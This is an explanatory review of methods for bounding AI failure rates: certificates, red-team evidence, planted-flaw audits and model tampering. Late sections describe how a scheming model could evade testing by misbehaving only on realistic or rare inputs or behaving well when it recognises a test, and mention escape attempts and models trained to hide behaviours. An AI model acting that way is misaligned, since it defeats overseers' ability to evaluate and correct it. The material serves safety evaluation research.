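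These methods estimate the elicitation probability p(x) of a prompt the tester has already chosen, so they don't show which untested prompts are dangerous. The overall failure rate depends on those prompts too. In the original toy system, where p(x) is always 0 or 1, the methods would add nothing because a single run would already reveal p(x). They are more useful for providing data for forecasts from near misses, which need accurate elicitation probabilities for many prompts.

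### Estimating the failure rate without a failing input

All of these methods need to produce the failure somewhere, in an altered test, an altered model or a set of recombined activations. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes calculating the failure rate from the model's structure, without finding an input that causes the failure. The group is particularly concerned about a model that deliberately behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Such a model might occasionally mistake a test for real use and misbehave, but too rarely for a red team to see it.

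The calculation uses a second network, a catastrophe detector, which reads the model's output and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The model and the detector together form one larger network. The tester describes the distribution of inputs with a formula, works out approximately what distribution of activations it produces in the first layer, uses that to work out the second layer, and continues through to the detector's output. The estimated failure rate is the probability that this output is 1.

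The simplest version treats each layer's activations as normally distributed and describes them by their averages and how they vary together. In the toy system, suppose one layer counts how many of the four fatal features are present, and the next signals a failure if the count is four. The count has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. For a normal distribution with these values, the chance of exceeding 3.5 is about 1 in 8 million, but the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The approximation describes typical inputs fairly well but underestimates the failure rate by a factor of more than 800.

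A second version describes the activations as a sum of features that switch on independently. For the toy system, this gives exactly the right answer, 0.1^4. The Alignment Research Center gives a similar example, in which a catastrophe requires 20 features at once and each is active 1% of the time, so the estimated probability is 10^−40. No feasible amount of sampling could find such a failure. But the estimate depends entirely on the features being independent. If all 20 always occurred together, the true probability would be 1%.

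The features also have to include those that lead to a catastrophe. Researchers usually find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. If the training data contain no catastrophes, the autoencoder may never learn the features that matter. The Alignment Research Center suggests calculating each layer's features from those of the layer before, so that they can reflect inputs too rare to appear in any sample. Even then, the usual training objective rewards a good description of typical behaviour. A feature for "lethality", for example, might be almost useless for describing ordinary inputs but essential for predicting a catastrophe. Researchers do not yet know how to define an objective that gives such features enough weight.

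In the proposal, the group acknowledges that its layer-by-layer approach has a few fundamental flaws and that nobody yet knows how to build a suitable catastrophe detector. The group also reports that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. Jacob Hilton and Gabe Wu, who worked on the proposal, also wrote the 2024 comparison in which input search did better than QLD.

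A more recent theoretical study has had better results on a simpler problem. As Parulekar and Liu report, Wu and colleagues (2026) considered wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method tracks the averages of the activations and how they vary together, but also how lopsided or heavy-tailed their distribution is, which the simplest version ignores. It can beat sampling, including for some rare events. Unlike these networks, however, a trained language model has learned many dependencies between its features, and no formula describes the prompts that people send it.

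## Can a guarantee cover inputs that were never tested?

A certificate is a proved bound on a system's behaviour over a defined set or distribution of inputs. It can cover untested inputs because the proof relies on facts such as how the system reaches its answers or how the tester drew the sample. Certificates differ mainly in what they cover, which may be inputs close to a given one, every possible prompt, every response to one prompt, or the prompts that a particular generator produces.

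### Every input close to a tested one

Tests can't show how steeply a system's behaviour changes between tested inputs. Randomised smoothing alters the system so that this steepness has a known limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies the method to any image classifier. The smoothed version makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

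Suppose the most common answer has a probability p_A on a noisy copy, and the runner-up has a probability p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. The guarantee then covers, for example, any change of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 in each of 100 pixels.

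The proof covers the worst original classifier consistent with p_A. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the majority changes only if enough copies cross into a region where the classifier answers differently. In the worst case, that region begins at a flat boundary directly in the path of the movement. With a p_A of 90%, the boundary is 1.28σ away, so the image has to move at least 0.64 before the majority can change. The proof requires no assumptions about the original classifier, and the formula doesn't include the number of pixels. Smoothing provides the missing L in the Lipschitz condition, because Φ⁻¹ of an answer's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

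Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester estimates it from a sample of noisy copies of the input, and the certificate holds only at a stated confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, the 95% lower bound on p_A is 99.7%, by the same calculation as for a test without failures. This gives a radius of 2.75σ, which grows only to 3.43σ if 10,000 copies all get the same answer.

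More noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the test images. For a radius of 3, they needed four times as much noise. The share fell to 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44%.

The toy system shows how much smoothing can change a system. Suppose the tester makes many altered copies of an input, switching each feature with 20% probability, and takes a majority vote over the results. An input with all four fatal features keeps all of them in only 0.8^4 = 41% of the copies, so the majority pass and the smoothed system never fails. But smoothing would also remove any useful behaviour that depended on four features at once. Zhou and colleagues point out that the smoothed model can only be as accurate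 as the original is on altered inputs, and that smoothing mostly applies to classification. A chatbot's responses rarely match word for word, so there is usually no most common answer to return.

### Small edits to a text

Researchers smooth text classifiers by randomly deleting or replacing parts of the text, since words have no brightness to adjust as pixels do. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes tokens at random and measures how close two texts are by the number of edits between them. Its certificate guarantees that, with high probability, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every text within r edits of the original. *CluCERT* (2025) instead takes a vote over copies in which some words are replaced with words of similar meaning.

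Random deletion can protect a classifier against added text. Suppose a classifier deletes each token with a probability of 90% and labels 95% of the shortened copies of a prompt "harmful". If someone inserts six tokens, all six disappear in 53% of the new copies (0.9^6), which then follow the same distribution as copies of the original prompt. At least 50.5% of all copies (0.53 × 0.95) are therefore still labelled "harmful", so the majority label stays the same. With seven inserted tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 45%, too low to ensure a majority. A similar argument guarantees the majority label for up to five replaced tokens.

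The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise a harmful prompt from a tenth of its tokens. Smoothing also requires running the model many times. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a certificate that needs less computation and compares it with smoothing that uses about 2,000 runs per input.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work that used random deletion to protect language models against added text. The resulting guarantee depends on a detector of harmful prompts and is only about as good as the detector's accuracy on the original text. A certificate for five edits to "How do I make this poison?" would cover spelling mistakes and a few extra words, but not the same request in Portuguese.

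### Checking the network itself

Verification programs analyse the network's calculations instead of testing a sample of inputs. Exact methods translate the network into equations, then either find an input within a given distance of the original that changes the answer or prove that none exists. Conservative methods compute, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain every value the inputs could produce. They are faster but may fail to certify a safe network.

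Conservative methods tend to produce ranges that are too wide. Suppose a network copies a number between 0 and 1 and then subtracts the copy from the original. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each value gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, such errors can make the final range useless.

According to Cohen and colleagues, exact verification methods in 2019 could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and only if developers trained the networks in a way that limited what they could learn. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) says that verification techniques still do not scale to language models and lose too much precision. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds that existing verifiers assume each input has one fixed output, whereas a language model picks its tokens partly by chance.

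### Every possible prompt

A bound can cover every prompt if it comes from something that no prompt can influence. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this idea to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a much smaller guide model, which they train only on texts about that subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt. The system works as follows:

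1. The main model writes a response y to the prompt x. Its probability of writing this response is L(y|x).
2. The guide calculates G(y), the probability that it would have written the same response without any prompt.
3. If L(y|x)/G(y) is at most 2^(kN), where N is the number of tokens in the response and k is a limit set by the developer, the user gets the response.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again. After T rejected attempts, the system declines to answer.

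The probability that the system gives response y is therefore at most 2^(kN) × T × G(y), whatever the prompt. For example, if k is 5 and T is 1, the main model's probability can exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 32 per token on average. Consider an off-topic response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the guide. If each token has a probability of 50% under the main model, the factor is 500 and the system rejects the response. The system accepts it only if the main model's average probability per token is 3.2% or less, which makes the probability of producing all 20 tokens at most about 10^−30. For a response on the right subject, each token might have a probability of 10% under the guide. The bound is then greater than 1, so it doesn't limit the probability of that response.

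Emde and colleagues tested a medical chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, with a guide about one fortieth of its size. The main model alone scored 73.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They then set the limit so that no response in a collection of off-topic answers could have a probability above 1 in 100,000. They counted a question as correct only if the main model got it right and the system would have accepted the full correct answer. The score fell to 66.7%, and to 47.7% with a bound of 1 in 10 billion.

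The guarantee covers all prompts, but it limits the probability of each unwanted response separately, not the probability of getting any of them. Nobody can list every way of wording an off-topic answer, so the researchers checked the bound on a finite collection of such answers. In their example, a developer's system handles 10 requests a second and the developer can tolerate one off-topic response a year. They suggest a bound of about 1 in a billion, which is about right for one particular response. If there were a thousand unwanted responses, the bound on getting any of them would be a thousand times higher.

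The guide also can't detect whether a response fits the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. A small guide can't reliably distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, either. Emde and colleagues accept that their method can keep a model on its subject but probably can't make its answers on that subject safe. A guide for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover almost everything that users legitimately ask, so it is hard to see what it could leave out.

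### Every response to one prompt

BEAVER fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the model's response will satisfy a given rule, such as containing no private email address. A tester could estimate this probability by sampling responses, but it is certain to lie within BEAVER's bounds. BEAVER can guarantee this because each run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

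In an invented example, a model might respond to a request for someone's email address as follows:

1. The first run shows that the response begins with "Unknown" 70% of the time, with the private address (a single token here) 20% of the time, and with something else 10% of the time.
2. BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. It runs the model on "Unknown" and finds that 90% of these responses stop there. That makes 63% of all responses complete and harmless.
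3. It then extends the private address, and finds that the response stops there 75% of the time. That makes 15% of all responses complete and harmful.

After three runs, the probability of a leak must be between 15% and 37%, because unfinished responses still account for 22% of the probability. Further runs can only narrow this range. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, when each run extends one unfinished response, no other order needs fewer runs to deal with every response above a given probability.

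BEAVER tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of a bad response was above 10%, and safe if it was 10% or less. When Llama 3.3 70B continued texts chosen to provoke toxic language, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, leaving 20 undecided. For Qwen3 4B, it certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes on average.

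A method based on sampling certified only 34 prompts as risky for Llama, with the same limit of 2,500 runs per prompt. Like BEAVER, it had to give bounds that were certain to hold, so it added up the probabilities of the different responses it drew. An ordinary statistical test would have done much better. The limit allows at least 78 responses of 32 tokens per prompt, and on average at least 76% of Llama's responses were toxic. About 59 toxic responses out of 78 would leave no reasonable doubt that the rate was above 10%. BEAVER's advantage over such a test is that its bounds don't depend on chance, so another tester with the same model and settings will get the same result.

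The bounds are still far too wide to show that a failure is rare. On the toxicity task, BEAVER left between about 22% and 39% of the probability unresolved on average, depending on the model. To certify a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, it would have to resolve more than 99.99% of it. The tests also allowed at most 32 tokens, and the number of possible responses grows rapidly with length.

For models that reason at length before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answers that could follow. Each certificate therefore covers all answers to a given piece of sampled reasoning, but not other reasoning the model might produce. In a programming task, they looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning had passed a security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for another, the final answer still had a more than 10% chance of containing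 insecure code.

### Every prompt that a generator can produce

Lumos is a language for writing programs that generate test prompts. The tester lists concepts or questions and the connections between them, and the program picks some at random and inserts them into a template. For example, one program picks three related harmful questions and asks them in a single conversation, which counts as safe only if all three responses are safe. Lumos runs the program many times and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval. The result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the model responds safely to between 78% and 88% of the prompts from this program".

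This is an inference from a sample, but the program specifies the input distribution and draws the prompts independently. Chaudhary and colleagues also require that the judge and any other tools carry nothing over between prompts and don't change during the test.

They used Lumos to test two models that can interpret images, each with about 7 billion parameters. The program generated pictures of road scenes and asked whether the car needed to stop, or whether a right turn was possible. For each combination of question and weather, they drew 200 samples and calculated a 95% interval for the share of correct answers:

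| Question and model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Right turn, Llava 1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn, Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking, Llava 1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking, Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

The certificate for clear weather doesn't cover rain, and the tester couldn't have guessed whether rain would help or hurt, since it made the answers about turning worse and those about braking better. Testing on a mix of clear weather and rain doesn't solve the problem. Qwen2-VL answered 83.2% of the right-turn questions correctly in clear weather and 6.0% in rain. If the program had generated rain 5% of the time, the overall figure would have been about 79%, which would have almost completely hidden the near-total failure in rain.

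The scoring rule also matters because the correct answer about turning was always "yes", so a model that advised against turning because of poor visibility was marked wrong. Chaudhary and colleagues present the result as a critical safety risk, but they also describe one of these answers as overly cautious.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine BEAVER with sampling to certify what they call distributional risk. They draw 300 prompts, run BEAVER on each, and calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts in the distribution that BEAVER would certify as risky. In the email task, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of prompts in the distribution were risky for each model. In the toxicity task, the lower bound was 14% for Qwen3 4B and between 83% and 90% for three of the others.

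These figures are lower bounds because undecided prompts count as not risky. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, which requires counting undecided prompts as risky. For Qwen3 4B, this raises the number of possibly risky prompts from 54 to 158 out of 300, and the upper bound becomes about 58%. The distribution is also small, with at most 10,000 prompts, because each prompt combines one of 50 requests with one of 100 to 200 adversarial instructions. The sample size for a conclusion about new requests is at most 50.

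A certificate can also depend on how the model picks its tokens. BEAVER uses the model's raw probabilities, equivalent to a temperature of 1. When Chaudhary and colleagues ran it on prompts from Lumos, they found that Qwen3 4B had, on average over ten tests, at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address. When they instead took one response per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval for responses without a leak was 94% to 99%. Neither result is wrong, but a developer who published only one would mislead readers about how the model behaves under the other settings.

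### The error rate of a judge

Many of these guarantees rely on another model to judge the responses, and researchers have begun to certify the judges too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds how often a judge will mislabel a response as safe or unsafe. Such bounds usually come from testing the judge on labelled examples held out from training. The paper's method uses the training examples instead, so the developer doesn't have to set any aside.

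Good results on training examples prove little if the judge could have memorised them. A PAC-Bayes bound allows for this by adding a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe what the judge learned. When few bits are needed, training could have produced only a few different judges, so one of them is unlikely to fit the examples by luck. If a judge makes no mistakes on 792 training examples and what it learned takes up 80 bits, then by the paper's formula its error rate on new examples is below 8.4% at 95% confidence. If the 792 examples had been new to the judge, the bound would have been 0.4%.

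Lamb and colleagues tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, with about 300,000 examples, the upper limits they could certify for the judges' error rates ranged from 16.9% to 22.6%. An ordinary form of fine-tuning gave no useful bound because describing what the judge had learned took at least 800,000 bits.

The certificate applies only while the model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts all stay the same. If any of them changes, even through a routine model update, the developer has to calculate a new certificate from new data. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent, which is doubtful for a collection like BeaverTails if many of its requests are rewordings of one another. And since the bound covers all errors together, it may not reveal much about rare harms. If 1% of responses are harmful,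 a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of only 1%.

### What each guarantee leaves uncovered

| Method | What the certificate covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing of images | Every image within distance R of a given image | Images farther away, and the original classifier without smoothing |
| Smoothing of text | Every text within r edits of a given text | Translations and longer rewordings, and usually free-form responses |
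| Exact verification | Every input in a stated neighbourhood of a small network | Inputs outside the neighbourhood, and today's language models |
| VALID | Every prompt, for each listed off-topic response separately | Unlisted responses, the total over all wordings, and harmful answers on the permitted subject |
| BEAVER | Every response to one prompt, up to a maximum length | All other prompts, longer responses and other temperatures |
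| Lumos and distributional risk | The average over prompts from a stated generator, at a stated confidence | Prompts the generator can't produce, and rare ones that hardly affect the average |
| PAC-Bayes bounds for judges | A judge's average error on responses from one fixed model and prompt distribution | Any change to the model, its settings, its system prompt or its users' prompts |

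## What does a red team's search for failures show when it finds none?

A red team searches for failures by using each response to decide what to try next, rather than drawing prompts at random from a distribution. If one wording gets a hesitant response, the next prompt will probably stay close to it. This kind of adaptive testing has found failures in language models that fixed prompt sets missed.

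A failure found by a red team proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often users will run into it, because the team went looking for it. If the search finds nothing, the confidence bounds for random samples don't apply, because prompts chosen based on earlier responses aren't a sample from any stated distribution. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it used a hundred prompts. For a second trial, the red team has to start over with a different operator or random seed and use nothing from the first campaign.

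Software testers have the same difficulty with fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new parts of the code and alter them to make the next ones. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that this makes the results dependent on one another, so the usual statistics need a correction. According to *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, nobody can directly estimate the risk that remains after such a campaign finds no errors, but the probability that the next input will reach new code gives an upper bound. *STADS* (2018) found that this probability is a useful indicator in practice and that the bias from adaptive search is worst in the first 12 hours. A language model runs essentially the same code for every prompt, so it is unclear what could take the place of new code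 in such an estimate.

Even very long campaigns miss failures. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three open-source projects in which critical bugs survived years of continuous fuzzing. In one, the multimedia framework GStreamer, a security researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024.

### How much an empty search is worth

An empty search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same search would have succeeded on an unsafe model. Let q₁ be the probability that the search finds a failure if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it finds one if the model is acceptable. (q₀ is usually above zero, because an acceptable model may still fail occasionally and judges make mistakes.) An empty search then has a probability of 1 − q₁ for an unsafe model and 1 − q₀ for an acceptable one. It multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe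 by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), and Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits:

|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

One bit of evidence for safety halves the odds that the model is unsafe, and three bits divide them by eight. If the red team repeats the campaign independently, the bits from each campaign are added together. The table uses Kaur's illustrative values for q₁ and q₀, and shows what someone should believe after one campaign if they started 50% sure that the model was unsafe.

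| q₁ | q₀ | Bits from an empty search | Belief after an empty search | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 40% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

An empty search with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1 gives 3.17 bits of evidence. Getting that much from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, when the choice is between a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and half that. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five empty searches give only 2.92 bits in total. All three searches in the table have the same success rate against unsafe models, so a red team that reports only that rate hasn't given readers enough information to interpret an empty search.

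### Searching with and without near misses

A search is more likely to succeed if the results of earlier tests can guide later ones. In the version of the toy system where risk builds up gradually, an input's elicitation probability rises with each fatal feature. Suppose the tester can measure this probability and starts with an input that has none of the fatal features. The tester switches each of the 30 features in turn, keeps the switch that raises the probability most, and then tries all 30 again. Each round adds one fatal feature, so the search reaches the failure in four rounds, or about 120 tests. Random sampling would take 10,000 tests on average to produce an input with all four.

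The original toy system fails only when all four fatal features are present, so switching one feature makes no difference unless the other three are already there. Only about 1 ordinary input in 270 has at least three of the four. A tester who picks random starting points and tries all 30 switches on each would need roughly 8,400 tests on average to find a failure, which is hardly better than random sampling.

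Suppose the tester runs about 120 tests, sees no change in the score and finds no flaw. This practically rules out a gradual flaw, because the search would have found it. But the search had only about a 1.5% chance of finding an all-or-nothing flaw, so the result gives only about 0.02 bits of evidence against one. The scores don't add to that evidence, because they are just as flat when a system has an all-or-nothing flaw as when it has none.

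### Learning from weaker versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind looked for a way to find failures that are rare and all-or-nothing. They tested two kinds of simulated agent, one driving a car and one keeping a humanoid body upright, and counted any collision or fall as a failure. The typical humanoid agent fell once in every 110,000 attempts. Its training took about 300,000 attempts, and a tester who ran another 300,000 at random would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

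The final agents failed too rarely to show which starting conditions were dangerous, but they had failed much more often earlier in training. Uesato and colleagues used those earlier failures to train a network that predicts how likely a starting condition is to cause one, then ran the final agent on the conditions with the highest predictions. The median number of attempts needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 for the car, and from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid. They reported these reductions as factors of 198 and 3,100.

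They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. With random testing, 36 versions never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. Testing with the predictor soon made the weaker versions fall. The researchers could also estimate failure rates, because they set the probability of picking each starting condition and could correct for it by importance sampling. A human red team can't make this correction, because it doesn't know how likely it was to think of a given prompt.

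A simpler search re-ran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, even though that agent failed from other starting conditions. An agent can learn to handle the cases it met in training and still have the underlying weakness. For the same reason, a developer who retests a model only on jailbreaks that have already been fixed may find no failures. The predictor also assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of its weaker predecessors.

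### Testing the red team on a planted flaw

To estimate q₁, the red team can search a model known to be unsafe, such as one deliberately trained to have a flaw. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggests that tests of a model's safeguards include a version without them for comparison. This is a fairly weak control, because a red team that can get harmful answers from an unguarded model may still miss a subtle gap in the guarded one.

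*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) built 56 models for this purpose. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. In each run, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned one model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each behaviour appeared in four models, and the agent investigated each model 16 times, giving 64 runs per behaviour.

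With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of the 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. If the agent never raised false alarms, a search that found nothing would divide the odds that the model had the first behaviour by 16, and the odds that it had the second by only 1.4. When the agent was given transcripts from Petri, a program that holds long test conversations with a model, it identified the first behaviour in 37 runs and the second in 41. So q₁ depends on both the search and the flaw, and a tool that helps the agent find one flaw can make it more likely to miss another.

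The results also depended on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Some models learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The most successful tool had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue. It led to a correct guess in about 85% of runs on the models trained on documents, but its overall average of 58% implies only about 31% on the models that learned the same behaviours from conversations. A real flaw would probably come from something unintended in ordinary training rather than from either of these sources, so a developer has little basis for deciding which of these figures, if any, applies to its own model.

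Repeating the search may help less than the formula suggests. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. If each run had a 35.5% chance of finding any given flaw, ten runs would find that flaw about 99% of the time. If the agent always found 35.5% of flaws and never found the others, ten runs would find no more flaws than one. The results for animal welfare and deference suggest that the agent's actual performance falls between these two cases.

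These experiments don't give a value for q₀ either, since every model the agent investigated had a planted behaviour. Kaur thinks q₀ is even harder to estimate than q₁, because the red team needs a model it already knows is acceptable. If the red team can at least show that q₀ is below some value, putting that value in the formula gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

Human red teams are harder to calibrate than software. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a single team search ten planted models for deliberately hidden abilities. The team couldn't repeat the search once it knew the answers, so the study gives no detection rate. Automated agents can repeat a search many times, but the same study concluded that humans were still better at detection. If a model recognises the test and behaves better during it, q₁ will also be too high when measured on a control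 that is less likely to recognise the test.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

Red teams that do find failures often report an attack success rate, which readers use to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is valid only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and both measurements are accurate.

Published comparisons often fail the first condition because "success" means different things for different attacks. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. But they gave their own attack 392 responses to each request and the rival only one. A prompt with a 1% chance of eliciting a failure in each response will produce at least one failure in 392 responses 98% of the time.

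Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 undisguised requests to another Llama 2 model. When they sampled 50 responses per request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single response to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage came from trying more often.

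Some of the requests also weren't harmful, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and found only one where answering would clearly have violated the rules.

A judge's errors can make two equally safe models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the safe responses, which gives a measured failure rate of 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. Two judges can also rank models in opposite orders. In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the success rate of the same attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave 24% for Haiku and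 40% for 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each method of attack.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested language models by altering their weights or activations, much as engineers often test a structure under heavier loads than they expect it to carry. Someone who can make such changes has more power over a model than someone who can only write prompts, so the results of tampering might indicate what an untried prompt could achieve.

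Researchers tested 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, all trained to forget hazardous biological knowledge. On 64 of them, the better of two tampering attacks that retrained the model recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack kept secret from most of the researchers, and tampering still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Tampering results also improved predictions of how well the strongest prompt attack would work. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual success rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

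A search that finds almost nothing can be misleading, as it was for one of the forgetting methods. The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After training to forget, it answered 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, but tampering raised it to 66%, so most of the knowledge was still there. The failure of five prompt attacks was therefore poor evidence that the knowledge had gone, although the tampering result doesn't prove that some prompt could bring it out.

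Of the 65 models, 64 came from just eight training methods, with eight snapshots of each, so the evidence for prediction is narrower than the number of models suggests. In a separate test of nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, tampering again tended to succeed more than prompts did, but Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the two. Tampering also has a problem with q₀, because it recovered some knowledge from every model. A success is therefore little evidence of whether a particular model is vulnerable to prompts. If tampering ever failed on a model that was still useful, that would be much stronger evidence than a search with prompts that found no failures.

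### Can red teaming rule out scheming?

A scheming model is one that tries to get round its developer's safety measures. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that searching for bad behaviour could show that a model is scheming but probably can't show convincingly that it isn't.

In Redwood Research's example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. The developer wants a test that blocks 95% of schemers but only 10% of other models, which would leave a 1% chance of releasing a schemer (20% × 5%). In Kaur's terms, q₁ is 0.95 and q₀ is 0.1, so a clean result must divide the odds that the model is scheming by 18. Redwood Research rounds this to 20 and thinks red teaming might divide the odds by only 2, which would lower the developer's estimate from 20% to 11%. Even a method that gives the right answer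 90% of the time would divide the odds by only 9.

These figures are judgements, since nobody has a collection of real schemers to test. The best tool in *AuditBench* had an average success rate of 58%. If it never raised false alarms, a search that found nothing would divide the odds by 2.4. That is close to Redwood's guess, but the models in *AuditBench* weren't working out how to avoid discovery.

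A capable schemer has simple ways to look innocent. It might misbehave only when an input contains so much realistic detail that no tester could have made it up. Or it might misbehave on a small, arbitrary share of inputs. Suppose the developer can afford to test 0.1% as many inputs as the model will receive in use, and the model misbehaves just often enough to do so three times in use on average. It then has a 95% chance of misbehaving at least once in use, but only a 0.3% chance of doing so in a test on similar inputs. (This doesn't work for a model that will get only a few opportunities to do serious harm.)

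The obvious answer is to search harder, perhaps with methods that use the model's internals. But current models are easy to confuse, and a strong enough search will probably make any of them behave badly. Searching harder therefore raises q₀ as well as q₁. Redwood Research expects the developer to end up with one of three confusing results:

- The search finds nothing, and the developer can't be sure that it would have caught a schemer.
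- It finds behaviour that is somewhat bad but not clearly part of a plan, such as code with a security hole that might be an honest mistake.
- It finds very bad behaviour, which may only show that the search pushed a harmless model into producing nonsense.

To interpret any of these results, the developer would need to know how often a similar model that wasn't scheming would behave the same way, and nobody knows that. Testing models deliberately made to scheme could help, but only if the developer had good reason to think that real schemers would behave like them. The developer also has a commercial interest in the answer, and ambiguous results make it easy to choose the convenient interpretation.

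Redwood Research still recommends some red teaming, because the first scheming models may be careless enough to fall for a simple trap, such as a fake opportunity to escape. If a model tried to escape, lied about it and left messages for other copies of itself, that would be strong evidence of scheming, and a developer would be foolish not to look for it. The disagreement is over how much to rely on the search. For a responsible developer in a hurry, Redwood would put three times as much effort into other control measures as into red teaming. Those measures limit the damage a model can do even if it is scheming.

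## Do evaluation results hold when the inputs in use differ from the test?

Suppose the toy system passes its test of 520 items and the developer releases it in a new country, where each of the four fatal features is present in 30% of inputs instead of 10%. The other 26 features are as common as before. The failure rate is now 0.3^4, or 0.81%, which is 81 times as high as before. This is above the test's 95% upper bound of 0.57%, although the tester made no mistake. The developer could easily overlook the change, because the average number of features in an input rises only from 3 to 3.8.

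A distribution shift like this can make a test without failures uninformative. If every input in the new country had all four features, the system would always fail. More generally, Kaur notes that failures may be confined to inputs that hardly ever occur in the test but make up nearly all of those in use. A test without failures therefore puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless we make an assumption that links the two distributions.

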